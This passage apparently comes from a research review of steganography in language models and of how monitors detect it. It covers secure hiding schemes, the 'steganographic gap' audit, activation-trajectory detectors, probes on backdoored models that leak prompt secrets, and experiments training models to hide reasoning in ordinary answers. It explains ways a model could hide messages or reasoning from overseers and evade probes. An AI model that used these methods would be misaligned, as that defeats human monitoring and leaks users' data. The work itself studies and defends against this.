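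If stegotexts and clean texts have exactly the same distribution, no test on the output alone can separate them. Word counts, perplexity scores, neural network outputs and human readers' judgements will all have the same distribution for both. A monitor that flags 5% of clean texts will flag 5% of stegotexts, and its AUROC will be 0.5. Collecting more texts does not help, as long as the sender uses fresh randomness each time.

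### What the guarantee assumes

The proofs compare stegotexts with the model's ordinary output. Yan and colleagues point out that matching that output does not make a text convincing to people. In current experiments, programs usually stop generating as soon as they have hidden the last bit, so the text ends abruptly. A monitor could check for such endings even if every token followed the model's probabilities.

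Sender and receiver normally need a shared key. According to *Public-Key Steganography*, hiding a message without a shared secret is impossible under the statistical definition but possible under the computational one. Two copies of the same model might share a secret because they have the same weights, but they would still need to use it consistently.

Most methods also require the model's exact probabilities, and the receiver usually needs the same model and prompt as the sender. Unstable probabilities and inconsistent tokenisation can prevent the receiver from reading the message correctly. They also hamper monitors, and do not necessarily make the message easier to detect. According to Yan and colleagues, one provably secure solution to the tokenisation problem can carry no hidden information if it has to work with the model's whole vocabulary.

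The sender does not always need exact probabilities, either. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* describes a method that needs only a model service where users can set the random seed. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) achieves perfect security for simple sources where each item depends on only a limited number of earlier ones. The sender must know that number but not the probabilities. The paper also shows that some assumptions about the source are unavoidable.

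The guarantee holds only against observers who see nothing but the output. It does not apply to a monitor that reads the model's activations or records the probabilities used to sample each token.

### When an outside program draws the tokens

Normally, a chatbot's model calculates the probabilities of possible next tokens, and a separate program draws one using random numbers that the model does not receive. The proofs assume that the sender controls this draw, so they do not directly cover a model hiding a message by itself.

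Such a model can influence the draw only through its probabilities. It could make some tokens more likely when the next hidden bit is 0 and others more likely when it is 1. If the adjustments were exact, the adjusted distributions would average out to the normal one over random payloads, and someone who saw only the text would notice nothing. Perfect hiding is therefore possible in principle even with an outside sampler. But the model would have to encrypt the payload internally, compute what its normal probabilities would have been and adjust them very precisely. This is much harder than running a hiding program that has direct access to the probabilities.

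The adjustments would also leave evidence in the model's next-token probabilities. If the text's overall distribution stays normal, the average entropy of these probabilities has to fall by exactly as many bits as each token reveals about the payload. In the train example, the normal entropy is 1.57 bits, so hiding half a bit in that word would reduce the average to 1.07. An operator who records the probabilities could look for this drop, but would need to know the normal entropy. The experiment described earlier on hiding inside a model fits this reasoning, since the classifier that used the model's complete output scores did far better than the one that used only text features.

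An operator can also record the sampler's random numbers and rerun the model with them. The rerun should reproduce the original text, apart from small numerical differences. A mismatch could expose tampering with the sampler, but this check would miss a model that hides messages by adjusting its probabilities, because the rerun would repeat the adjustments. An AI agent with access to a computer could still control the sampling by running a message-hiding program on a separate open model and pasting the result into its own output.

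### No clean reasoning to compare with

All these calculations require a reference distribution of clean texts. Anwar and colleagues consider collecting one infeasible for chains of thought, because nobody knows which traces are clean.

Detection is harder when the supposedly clean reference texts contain hidden content. The largest possible difference between a detector's catch rate and its false-positive rate equals the total variation distance between the suspect texts and the reference texts. If half of the reference texts contain hidden content of the same kind, this distance is half what it would be with a clean reference. If all of them do, the distance is zero, and the detector will treat the hidden content as normal.

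Hidden content can look completely normal, so searching for strange wording can miss it. An earlier version of the model is also an unreliable reference, because training can change a model's reasoning for many legitimate reasons.

### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues propose measuring what a text allows its readers to do instead of how unusual it looks. They compare a Receiver, which may know the code, with a Sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that does not. Both attempt a task with known answers, first without the suspect text and then with it. The improvement is the text's usable information for that reader. If $I_{\text{rec}}$ and $I_{\text{sen}}$ are the improvements of the Receiver and the Sentinel, the steganographic gap and its normalised version are

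$$\Delta = I_{\text{rec}} - I_{\text{sen}}, \qquad \tilde\Delta = 1 - \frac{I_{\text{sen}}}{I_{\text{rec}}}$$

Suppose both models answer 50% of yes-or-no questions correctly without the text. With the text, the Receiver answers 98% correctly and the Sentinel 60%. The improvements are 48 and 10 percentage points, so the gap is 38 points. Dividing the gap by the Receiver's improvement gives a normalised gap of 0.79, so 79% of the benefit is available only to the Receiver.

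To examine a chain of thought, an auditor uses the model that wrote it as the Receiver. Both models must answer immediately, so that they rely on the supplied reasoning rather than on their own new reasoning.

This approach needs no reference distribution. It can also be sensitive to very short messages if they matter for the task. A single hidden bit may barely change a text's statistics, but it can produce a large gap if it determines whether an applicant gets a loan.

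### Tests on codes and ciphers

Anwar and colleagues first tested the measure by deliberately making the text harder for the Sentinel to read. The Receiver, Qwen2.5-14B, saw its own reasoning on maths problems, exam questions and coin-flip puzzles in plain text. The Sentinel saw the same reasoning with a varying share of the words in Rot13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. When the Sentinel was another copy of the same model, the normalised gap rose from 0 with no words encoded to 1 with all words encoded. This shows that the measure responds as intended, but the result was almost guaranteed because only the Sentinel's text was encoded.

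A more realistic test used three models that tracked a coin. One reasoned normally, and the other two were trained to use code words. The first of these wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and the second could also use "East" for heads and "West" for tails.

| Receiver | Sentinel | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four code words | No code words | 0.92 |
| Two code words | No code words | 0.70 |
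| Four code words | Two code words | 0.29 |
| No code words | No code words | 0.01 |

In the second and third rows, two code words were unfamiliar to the Sentinel, yet the gaps were very different. Counting unfamiliar words would therefore have been a poor substitute for testing what the Sentinel could interpret.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 2,000 to 6,000 examples of reasoning in a cipher. The model had to write programs with a backdoor that a secret input would activate, and the audit tested whether a reader could recover this input from the reasoning. For every Sentinel, the gap grew with the amount of fine-tuning. It was larger for Sentinels based on GPT-5 than for those based on GPT-4.1, even though GPT-5 is the more capable model. Anwar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 may have found the cipher easier to read because it came from a version of the same model, or that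 GPT-5's safeguards may have interfered.

With more time to analyze the coin-flip reasoning, the Sentinel decoded "Sun" and "Moon" more often, and the gap shrank. A paraphrasing model trained to reduce the gap nearly eliminated it by making the reasoning clearer to the Sentinel while keeping it useful to the Receiver.

These experiments mostly concern encoded reasoning and offer little evidence about steganographic reasoning.

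### Tests on innocent-looking summaries

The loan experiments are closer to steganographic messaging. They tested four signals for an applicant's nationality besides the heading and list styles described earlier. The Receiver had been trained on the signal and decided every case as trained. The Sentinel, trained on 1,500 ordinary summaries, got 68.2% of new ones right, close to the 70% possible from the financial details alone.

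| Signal for nationality | Sentinel's accuracy | Gap, original text | Gap, mild paraphrase | Gap, aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper-case or lower-case headings | 48% | 52 points | 51 points | 13 points |
| Numbered or bulleted lists | 66% | 34 points | 29 points | 8 points |
| "Employment" or "job" | 73% | 28 points | 12 points | −32 points |
| Active or passive voice | 74% | 27 points | −23 points | −21 points |
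| Neutral summary or invented risk categories | 52% | 48 points | 47 points | 42 points |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 72% | 28 points | 29 points | 30 points |

All six signals produced a positive gap in the original summaries. A negative gap after paraphrasing means that the altered text misled the Receiver into doing worse than the Sentinel. The last two signals remained even after the aggressive paraphrase because they were part of the meaning, so a structural monitor could easily miss them too.

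Part of the gap came from the summaries' length and style rather than hidden information. The summaries with upper-case or lower-case headings were longer and more analytical than those the Sentinel had trained on, and it approved applicants regardless of their finances. When the Sentinel first rewrote each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose from 47.8% to 65.2%, which would reduce the gap from 52 points to about 35. An auditor who had not investigated the cause would have overestimated how much hidden information the summaries contained.

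A separate loan experiment produced no positive gap. Its model learned to describe applicants of one nationality in a positive tone and those of the other in a negative one. The trained model and an untrained Sentinel both predicted about 88% of the loan decisions from the summaries, so the tone was not a private code. The summaries still passed on a biased decision without mentioning nationality, which shows that a text can be harmful even when the gap is zero.

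### What the measure requires and what it can miss

An auditor must be able to give the same text to both models and test their responses without real-world consequences. The hidden information also has to affect the answers during the test. If a model receives an instruction but waits a month to act on it, a short test may find nothing.

The result also depends on the task. In one experiment, Rot13 left the numbers in a maths solution readable, so the gap for predicting the answer was close to zero. The gap for detecting whether the model had mentioned being evaluated rose sharply, because that information was in the encoded words. A watermark that identifies a text's source would produce no gap in either task, although a statistical detector might find it.

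Errors in measuring ability can distort the gap in either direction. If a poor prompt prevents the Sentinel from using information it could understand, the gap will be too large. If the Receiver deliberately performs badly, the gap will be too small. Anwar and colleagues suggest comparing several Sentinels and concealing which ones the auditor is using, which would make it harder for the Receiver to match their performance. Even a reliable gap does not prove intent, since the Receiver may be better at understanding difficult text.

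Anwar and colleagues argue that the gap could reveal perfectly secure steganography, because a hidden message still has to influence its recipient. That follows from the definition if the audit includes the right task, but none of their experiments used a perfectly secure method. They also prove that for any finite set of tasks, some hidden payload will produce no gap on any of them. A payload can also go undetected if it is useful only when combined with information that is available in normal use but missing from the test. An auditor therefore has to decide in advance which uses of hidden information would be dangerous, and reproduce the conditions under which a model could act on it.

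## The geometry of internal activations

Even a message that is undetectable in the text may leave evidence in the model's activations. But activations also encode the text's wording and topic, along with whatever else the model has computed. For example, if a probe is trained to recognise wrong answers and most of the wrong answers in its training data are about physics, it may learn to recognise physics instead.

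Probes do seem to rely on such shortcuts. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to recognise plausible continuations of everyday events. It was 88.6% accurate on new examples of that task but averaged 62.6% on eight other tasks.

### Measuring movement instead of position

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer adds an update to the token's activation vector. If $h_\ell$ is the vector before an update and $h_{\ell+1}$ the vector after it, the displacement is

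$$d_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell$$

Whatever the layer leaves unchanged cancels out in this subtraction. That often includes information about which word the token is, so displacements should reveal less about wording than the activations do.

Real activation vectors contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the effect. The table gives invented activations for the last token of two texts.

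| Point in the model | Text about a train | Text about a bakery |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (10, 2) | (1, 9) |
| After one layer | (13, 6) | (4, 13) |
| After two layers | (17, 3) | (8, 10) |

The texts start far apart, but both move by (3, 4) and then by (4, −3). A detector that receives only these displacements can't distinguish the text about the train from the one about the bakery.

The speed of a trajectory is the length of each displacement, which is √(3² + 4²) = 5 for both steps. Curvature describes how much the direction changes between steps. One common measure is the cosine of the angle between two successive displacements:

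$$\kappa = \frac{d_1 \cdot d_2}{\lVert d_1\rVert\,\lVert d_2\rVert} = \frac{3\times4 + 4\times(-3)}{5\times5} = 0$$

According to *Geometry of Divergence* (2026), values near 1 mean the path keeps its direction and values near −1 mean it abruptly reverses. A value of 0 means a right-angled turn. Other papers report the angle itself, so a higher number means a sharper bend instead of a straighter path.

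Researchers also track how activations at a fixed layer change from one token or reasoning step to the next. Subtracting one activation from the next cancels what neighbouring tokens share, such as their topic, but keeps the difference between the words themselves. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (Furuya and Tanimura, 2026) therefore leaves out the input layer, where activations change mostly because the word changes.

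Subtracting between layers doesn't remove all the wording either, because a layer's update depends partly on the word it is processing. But some evidence suggests that the shape of the path reflects more than wording. In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026), the path through GPT-2 turned by an average of 0.78 radians (about 45 degrees) for reasoning prompts, compared with 0.31 radians (about 18 degrees) for prompts that varied only in their wording. Two other small models gave similar figures, and the difference nearly disappeared when random embeddings replaced the learned ones. The two sets of prompts may also have differed in ways other than the reasoning they required, so this doesn't prove that curvature measures reasoning.

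### Long answers and winding paths

The length of an answer can also distort its geometry. Directness is the distance between the start and end of a path divided by the path's length. In the example, the path is 10 units long and ends 7.1 units from where it began, so its directness is 0.71. Longer paths tend to be less direct simply because they have more steps. A path of 100 equal steps in random directions typically ends about 10 step lengths from its start, which gives a directness of 0.1. With 400 steps, the directness falls to about 0.05.

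Models write longer answers to harder problems, so measures that don't correct for length make their reasoning look more erratic than it is. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) first found that harder problems produced less direct paths. The paper then predicted each answer's directness from its length and examined only the variation that length didn't explain. After this correction, harder problems tended to have more direct paths.

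The reversal was clearest in competitive programming, where the median correlation between difficulty and corrected directness was +0.41 for models trained to reason and −0.04 for comparable models without that training. The figures were +0.05 and −0.11 in mathematics, and +0.26 and +0.24 in logic puzzles. The shape of a path therefore contains information about difficulty, but how much depends on the subject and the model. Without a correction for length, a monitor could easily misclassify a long answer as a disordered one.

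Length also limits the practical value of Furuya and Tanimura's measure for predicting whether an answer is correct. For each token, it calculates how far the activations at each layer have moved since the previous token. It then averages these distances, giving the most weight to the layers that changed the current token's vector most. The measure needs no training, and a higher score should indicate a correct answer. The table compares its AUROC with that of a token count, where shorter answers count as more likely to be correct.

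| Model | Maths problems: activations | Maths problems: token count | Graduate-level science: activations | Graduate-level science: token count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Among Qwen3-4B answers of similar length, the activation measure still helped separate correct from incorrect ones, so the activations contain some information besides length. But counting tokens takes almost no computation and works about as well overall, or much better for some models. The activation measure was also weak for models without reasoning training, such as the version of Llama tested.

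Findings about curvature are similarly mixed. According to *Beyond Scalars* (2026), correct reasoning consistently combines large displacements with low curvature, while errors show the opposite pattern. *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces* (2026) compared useful reasoning with text that models kept writing after reaching a conclusion. Useful reasoning tended to have larger displacements, but the two groups overlapped considerably and barely differed in curvature. Damirchi and colleagues tested speed, curvature and several related measures on question-answering tasks, and none predicted correct answers consistently across tasks.

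### Training a detector on the whole path

A single number such as speed does not include the direction of movement. Damirchi and colleagues therefore trained a small recurrent network on the full displacement vectors for every token and every layer. They trained it on one task at a time and tested it on the others. For all eight training tasks, the network was 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points more accurate on the other tasks than a linear probe on the model's middle layer.

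They also trained the same network on raw activations, which makes it possible to check whether the subtraction helps. The figures below are average accuracies on unfamiliar tasks.

| Training task | Linear probe | Network on raw activations | Network on displacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 70.5% | 83.6% | 79.3% |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 71.0% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
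| OpenBookQA (science with everyday knowledge) | 65.1% | 69.9% | 76.8% |

Raw activations did better on the first task, about equally well on the second and much worse on the third. Much of the improvement over the probe therefore seems to come from using the whole path, with or without subtraction. The order of the steps matters too. A different network that received the same displacements but discarded their order reached only 73.2% accuracy after training on ARC-Challenge.

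Damirchi and colleagues attribute the poor result for raw activations on OpenBookQA to its prompts, which usually include a paragraph of facts that the network may have learned to rely on. That explanation fits the case for subtraction, but the evidence comes from only one of three tasks. Results on toxic language also weakly favor subtraction. On a dataset of subtle hate speech that the detectors had not trained on, displacements scored 0.4 to 2.2 points higher than raw activations for three of four models and 1.2 points lower for the fourth.

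### How much wording the detectors still expose

These accuracy figures show only indirectly whether a detector has stopped using wording. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) measures this directly for several detectors, using 1,172 correct answers to school science questions. One test trains a regression to predict a numerical summary of an answer's words from what the detector passes to its final decision stage. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. The other test checks whether answers that the detector represents similarly also share wording. A value of 1 means their wording is no more alike than that of answers picked at random.

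| Information passed to the decision stage | Wording predicted (R²) | Shared wording among similar answers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations, averaged over the answer | 0.191 | 3.13 |
| Raw activations, last token only | 0.086 | 2.26 |
| Displacements | 0.007 | 1.01 |
| Direction | 0.009 | 1.32 |
| Region | −0.003 | 1.05 |

By these measures, the displacement detector exposes almost no wording, but it also loses useful information. A linear probe on one layer's raw activations chose the correct answer to 68.6% of the questions, compared with 62.2% for the displacement detector. The train and bakery texts in the earlier example produced identical movements, but the same movement may be a sign of good reasoning in one position and bad reasoning in another.

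The researchers therefore restored a little information about position. The direction reading scales each activation vector to a length of one, which leaves only its direction. In the example, the starting points would become angles of 11 degrees for the train and 84 degrees for the bakery. The region reading replaces the position with the nearest of 128 learned reference points, like replacing an exact address with a postcode. Combined with displacements, the two readings raised accuracy on the science questions to 74.2%.

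The table of wording scores is encouraging, but it doesn't show that subtraction removed the wording. The raw activations contain 4,096 numbers per token, while the displacement score comes from a 256-number summary produced by a network trained to recognise correct answers. The direction and region summaries have only 32 numbers each. Training a network to produce such a small summary could remove most of the wording even if its input were raw activations. A fairer test would train the same network on raw activations and measure how much of the wording can be recovered from its summary. A low R² also shows only that this regression recovered little of the wording, and another method might recover more.

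There is stronger evidence that the combined detector transfers to new tasks. The table shows each detector's average accuracy on seven reasoning tasks it was not trained on, using Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training task | Linear probe | Displacements only | Displacements, direction and region |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 64.1% | 63.2% | 75.2% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 58.1% | 65.7% | 72.7% |
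| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 45.6% | 58.2% | 66.7% |

After training on ARC-Challenge, displacements alone did slightly worse than the linear probe, although Damirchi and colleagues found that displacements had a clear advantage with the same training task. The two papers use different sets of test tasks and choose the probe's layer differently, which may explain the disagreement. The combined detector did better on average than both alternatives for each of three language models.

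It also transferred to factual errors, but the model's own token probabilities did better on three of the four factual tests. On news passages in which the wrong versions changed a single fact, the combined detector chose the correct version 58.2% of the time. Choosing the version with the highest average log probability per token was right 72.3% of the time.

All these figures come from choosing among several supplied answers, so they don't show how well the detector would judge a single answer.

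### Locating the first wrong step

A detector can also score each step of a solution separately. In *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, Alvarez and Baheri (2026) average the activations of the tokens in each step and look for sudden departures from their usual movement in correct reasoning. They built two versions. The first adjusts its measurements using steps known to be correct, so it can't serve as a real detector. The usable version is a recurrent network trained to imitate the first from raw activations alone. The last column of the table shows a simpler alternative based on the entropy of the model's token probabilities.

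| Benchmark | AUROC, with known correct steps | AUROC, usable version | First error located, usable version | First error located, token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 0.91 | 0.75 | 34.4% | 46.3% |
| PRM800K | 0.99 | 1.00 | 92.9% | 43.8% |
| HaluEval | 0.94 | 0.88 | 78.6% | 42.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.96 | 0.97 | 96.8% | 68.5% |

The usable version did very well on two benchmarks, but on ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions, token entropy located the first error more often. The HaluEval result may have little to do with geometry. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* excludes HaluEval because always choosing the shorter answer is right 95.9% of the time. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.97 on it. That classifier judged whole answers instead of steps, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but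 they show that wording alone can largely separate correct from incorrect answers on HaluEval.

The usable version also failed on unfamiliar models. Its AUROC was about 0.94 when Alvarez and Baheri trained and tested it on the same language model, but between 0.33 and 0.59 when they tested it on a different one. When they tested it on a benchmark left out of training, the AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.63. The version with known correct steps transferred much better, particularly across models. This suggests that the activations contain a more general signal, but it is unclear how much of that success came from the labels the version received.

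Alvarez and Baheri point out a more basic limit. If a model makes an error while its activations look the same as they do in correct reasoning, a detector based on geometry is not guaranteed to find it.

Detecting errors also differs from detecting hidden messages, because a model can hide a message in a correct solution and most wrong answers hide nothing. These detectors learned from examples that researchers had labelled right or wrong, or useful or superfluous. None of the labels indicated whether a text contained a hidden message, so even a perfect score would not show that a detector could find one.

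### Probes for hidden payloads

To find a hidden message in activations, a probe has to learn from examples in which researchers know the message. Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) created such examples in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* by fine-tuning models to leak secrets. In their scenario, an organisation runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers to keep its data private, but an attacker has tampered with the model. When a prompt contains a secret such as a password, the model hides it in the ordinary text of its answer. The organisation publishes the answer, and the attacker decodes the secret.

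In steganographic messaging, the model had to convert a four-letter payload into 32 bits and hide them in the next 32 tokens. Each token belonged to one of two groups, as in the earlier example with "noon" and "dawn", so each choice of token encoded one bit. Whether probes can find reasoning that is missing from a model's text is a separate question.

Comparing the model's outputs with those of the original version isn't enough to detect this, since harmless fine-tuning shifts output statistics too. Westphal and colleagues found that the tampered models' perplexity and KL divergence stayed within the range typical of heavy fine-tuning. They also calculated that a model could hide ten bits per token with very little divergence, but this calculation is less convincing because it assumes that the token needed to encode the message is always the model's second choice. Ten bits per token would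 require 1,024 groups of tokens, and the most likely token in a randomly chosen group would usually be far less likely than the model's second choice.

For each of the 32 positions, a probe was trained to predict whether the hidden bit was 0 or 1, using activations from 1,000 answers, each with a different secret. At the final layer, the probes were 95% to 100% accurate for most of the tampered models, compared with about 60% for the original models. Probes on the original models do better than chance (50%) because the secret is in those models' prompts too, so their activations contain some information about it.

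The difference was small in the earlier layers and appeared mainly at the end. This makes sense because the final layer's activations determine the next-token probabilities, and in a tampered model the next token carries the hidden bit. The probe may therefore do little more than predict which group the next token will come from. Someone who knew the code could get the same information by decoding the text, without looking at activations.

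A second kind of probe is more useful in practice because it doesn't require the code. It uses the activations from all 32 tokens to predict a vector that represents the secret. Its score is the cosine similarity between the predicted and true vectors. If the secret is much easier to recover from a suspect model than from the original version, the suspect model may be preparing to leak it.

Fine-tuning only on hidden messages made the models considerably worse at standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, which an operator might notice. Westphal and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with models that had also trained on ordinary instructions. These models lost less ability, but the probes still worked. Bit accuracy was at least 96% in 15 of 16 cases. In all 16, the secret was easier to recover than from the original model. In one case, the similarity score rose from 0.18 to 0.51.

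In a further test, the researchers scrambled the payload so that nobody could decode the secret from the output. The secret-recovery probe still scored higher than on the original model in every case except one of the two Ministral models. The bit probes succeeded in only three of eight cases. This suggests the secret-recovery probe can detect traces of the hiding process itself, even when the text can't be decoded.

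### What the defender has to know

Both kinds of probe require access to activations and examples with known secrets, which an operator can plant in test prompts. To train the bit probes, the operator must also know how the model converts each secret into bits, which an attacker would normally keep private.

The operator can use the secret-recovery probe without the code, but still has to guess what kind of information the model leaks. In the experiments, the prompts labelled the secret as a secret, and every secret had four letters. A test with four-letter strings might miss a model that leaked only account numbers, or only text in a certain format. The operator also needs the original model for comparison, because activations normally contain some information about the prompt. For example, a similarity score of 0.3 is hard to interpret without knowing that the original model scores 0.2.

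Comparing a fine-tuned model with the original doesn't show how often the probes would flag harmless models. Fine-tuning a model to summarise documents accurately, for example, might also make details of the prompt easier to recover from its activations, and a probe could then flag it. To measure the false-positive rate, researchers would need to run the same probes on many models fine-tuned for ordinary purposes.

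Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) tested the secret-recovery probe on five models with 8 or 14 billion parameters in *Now You (Still) See Me*. They expanded the secrets to any four keyboard characters, which allows about 81 million possibilities, and added a probe that uses a small neural network instead of a linear regression. Their rule flagged a model only if its score was above the original model's normal range at every layer they checked. They set that range to give a false-positive rate of 5% on the original model. The linear and neural-network probes each flagged four of the five tampered models, but they missed different ones, so together they flagged all five.

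However, the researchers also found that models can be trained to leak secrets in a way that neither probe detects.

### Restoring detection with a fixed template

They then restored detection by changing the test prompts. Ordinary test prompts vary in both content and phrasing. The new ones all followed the template "Can you help me [DO] my [THING]?", and only the words in the two slots and the secret changed. For example, one prompt might be "Can you help me repair my bicycle?" and another "Can you help me plan my holiday?"

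Each test used 2,000 prompts. The researchers started with 250 that followed the template and 1,750 varied ones, then increased the number of template prompts by 250 at a time until there were no varied ones left. At every stage, they trained new probes to recover the secret and tested them on a held-out fifth of the examples. They did the same with the original model, using the same prompt mixtures.

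The secrets became easier to recover from the tampered models as the share of template prompts grew. The scores of all five tampered models were clearly separate from those of their original versions with both the linear probe and the neural network.

The leak the probes detected still worked. With the template, the models encoded about 98% to 99% of the individual bits correctly. They transmitted the complete secret in 52% to 77% of cases, at most six percentage points less often than with ordinary prompts.

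The researchers chose this kind of prompt because their theory predicted that it would help. The theory divides a prompt into the secret, the content of the request and the incidental wording, which could change without changing the request. It also divides the model's activations into a part that varies with the content and a part that depends only on the incidental wording. If the content part looks the same as it would in the original model, whatever the secret is, then the secret can reach the output only through a combination of the two parts.

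A simple case has one secret bit and one bit that depends on the phrasing. The model's internal signal is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match.

| Secret bit | Phrasing bit | Internal signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the phrasing varies at random, the signal reveals nothing about the secret. When the signal is 1, the secret is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The phrasing alone reveals nothing either. But anyone who has both can work out the secret. Information theorists call this synergy, and measure it as the information that two variables provide together minus what each provides separately:

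$$\text{Syn}(S; X_1, X_2) = I(S; X_1, X_2) - I(S; X_1) - I(S; X_2)$$

Here $S$ is the secret, $X_1$ is the signal and $X_2$ is the phrasing. The signal and the phrasing together provide one bit of information about the secret, but neither provides any alone, so the synergy is one bit. A simple probe would have difficulty with real activations of this kind, because it would have to learn which details of the phrasing matter and how they combine with the signal.

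A template fixes the phrasing bit. If the bit is always 0, only the first and third rows of the table remain, and the signal equals the secret. If it is always 1, the signal is the opposite of the secret, which a probe can learn just as easily.

The general result limits how much of the secret the incidental wording can conceal:

$$I(S; R \mid C) \ge H(S \mid C) - \eta - \delta$$

The left-hand side is the information about the secret $S$ in the content part of the activations, $R$, once the content $C$ is known. $H(S \mid C)$ is the size of the secret in bits, $\eta$ is the most uncertainty that the incidental wording can add, and $\delta$ is the uncertainty about the secret that remains after someone decodes the output. Four random keyboard characters contain about 26 bits. If the wording can vary by only 5 bits and decoding leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, the content part must contain at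 least 20 bits of information about the secret. With freely varied prompts, $\eta$ could easily exceed 26 bits, and the formula would give no useful lower bound.

The formula shows that information must be present, but not that a simple probe can find it. Dividing activations into two neat parts is also an idealisation, and the researchers did not measure $\eta$ for their template. The agreement across five models is good evidence that the theory describes these models, but they had not been trained with template prompts in mind, so the experiment doesn't show how the test would perform against an attacker who expected it.

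Making prompts too uniform causes a different problem. In experiments where only the secret changed between prompts, even the original models' activations revealed a lot about it, because almost any difference between activations had to come from the secret. An operator who looked only at the suspect model's score could then conclude that a model is leaking when it isn't, so the original model has to receive the same prompts for comparison.

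The template test is better suited to checking a model before use than to monitoring its answers afterwards. An operator can send thousands of template prompts with invented secrets to a newly downloaded model and its original version, then compare the results. Real users phrase their requests in many ways, and the probes had failed when phrasing varied like this.

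## Reasoning that is encoded or hidden in a chain of thought

The payload probes had a known target because researchers put the secret in the prompt. Hidden reasoning gives a monitor less information, because the intermediate results exist only if the model works them out, and it may do that without writing anything down. It is also unclear how much hidden reasoning occurs. When Schulz and colleagues published their experiments in September 2026, nobody had observed steganographic reasoning in a model in public use, so they had tried to produce it deliberately.

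### Hiding a calculation inside an answer

The researchers gave each model an ordinary question, an unrelated step-by-step calculation, and a rule for recording the result of every step in the answer, for example by bolding some words. The answer had to end with a line giving the final result, which they removed before GPT-5-mini rated how suspicious the text looked. They also switched off the model's private reasoning, so any working had to appear in the answer or remain inside the model.

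In the messaging tests, the prompt supplied the result of each step. In the encoded-reasoning tests, the model wrote its reasoning as a line of code words and had no ordinary question to answer.

A correct final result doesn't show that a model used the steps it wrote. In the simplest calculation, a state starts at 0 and each instruction either keeps it or flips it. A model can find the final state by counting the flips, without writing down the state after each instruction. The shell game with five cups is harder to shortcut because the order of the moves matters. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, a model with a fixed number of layers can't track the ball through arbitrarily many moves unless it writes down positions along the way. Schulz and colleagues therefore also measured how well each model did with no written steps.

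Several leading models could hide supplied numbers in text when given instructions and two worked examples. Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly encoded 87% of the numbers in text that GPT-5-mini rated 1.2 out of 10 on average. When the models had to work out the numbers themselves over ten steps, their answers were either accurate or inconspicuous, but almost never both.

Accuracy at each position helps to explain the failure. It stayed near 100% throughout in messaging, but in steganographic reasoning the first few values were right and the rest were no better than guesses. Schulz and colleagues infer that the models worked out a few values internally and wrote them down, but never used what they had written to calculate the next step.

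Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, produced the same pattern. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and messaging within about a hundred training steps. After 760 steps of training in steganographic reasoning, it recorded 69% of the values in a five-step calculation correctly, about the same as the 70% it would average by getting two values right and guessing the other three by coin toss. When allowed to invent its own code, the model reached 98% for encoded reasoning and 99% for messaging, but stayed between 54% and 59% for steganographic reasoning.

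The exception was the packing puzzle, where GPT-5.5 used the presence or absence of item A in each selection to encode all 24 states of a keep-or-flip calculation. Its final result was right 92% of the time, compared with 46% without written steps, which is no better than guessing. The other eight models failed with prompting alone, but Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned a nine-step version within about twenty steps of reinforcement learning. A larger Qwen model learned it even when the reward depended only on the final result and not on using the code, though the prompt still described the code.

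Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates finished examples, was the only method that produced steganographic reasoning in ordinary answers, and it often failed. The table shows how many training steps each of five models needed to record 95% of the values correctly, or the accuracy it reached if it fell short. In the running sum, the model keeps only the remainder after division by three. Guessing would give 33% accuracy on the sum and 20% on the shell game.

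| Model | Sum: messaging | Sum: steganographic reasoning | Shell game: messaging | Shell game: steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | 40% after 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | 39% after 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | 52% after 21,000 | 1,900 | 50% after 19,000 |

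Encoded reasoning took every model at most 200 steps. Schulz and colleagues suspect that steganographic reasoning is hard because the model has to read its last value, calculate the next one, encode it and continue an unrelated text while producing a single token. In the packing puzzle, the model doesn't have to continue an unrelated text, since any choice of items will do. They didn't test this explanation.

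Progress could also be sudden. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B got no nine-step sum completely right until training step 4,300, and fewer than 10% until about step 9,500. It passed 90% within roughly 900 more training steps. A developer who counted only complete successes would have had little warning of the jump.

### Checking that the model uses what it writes

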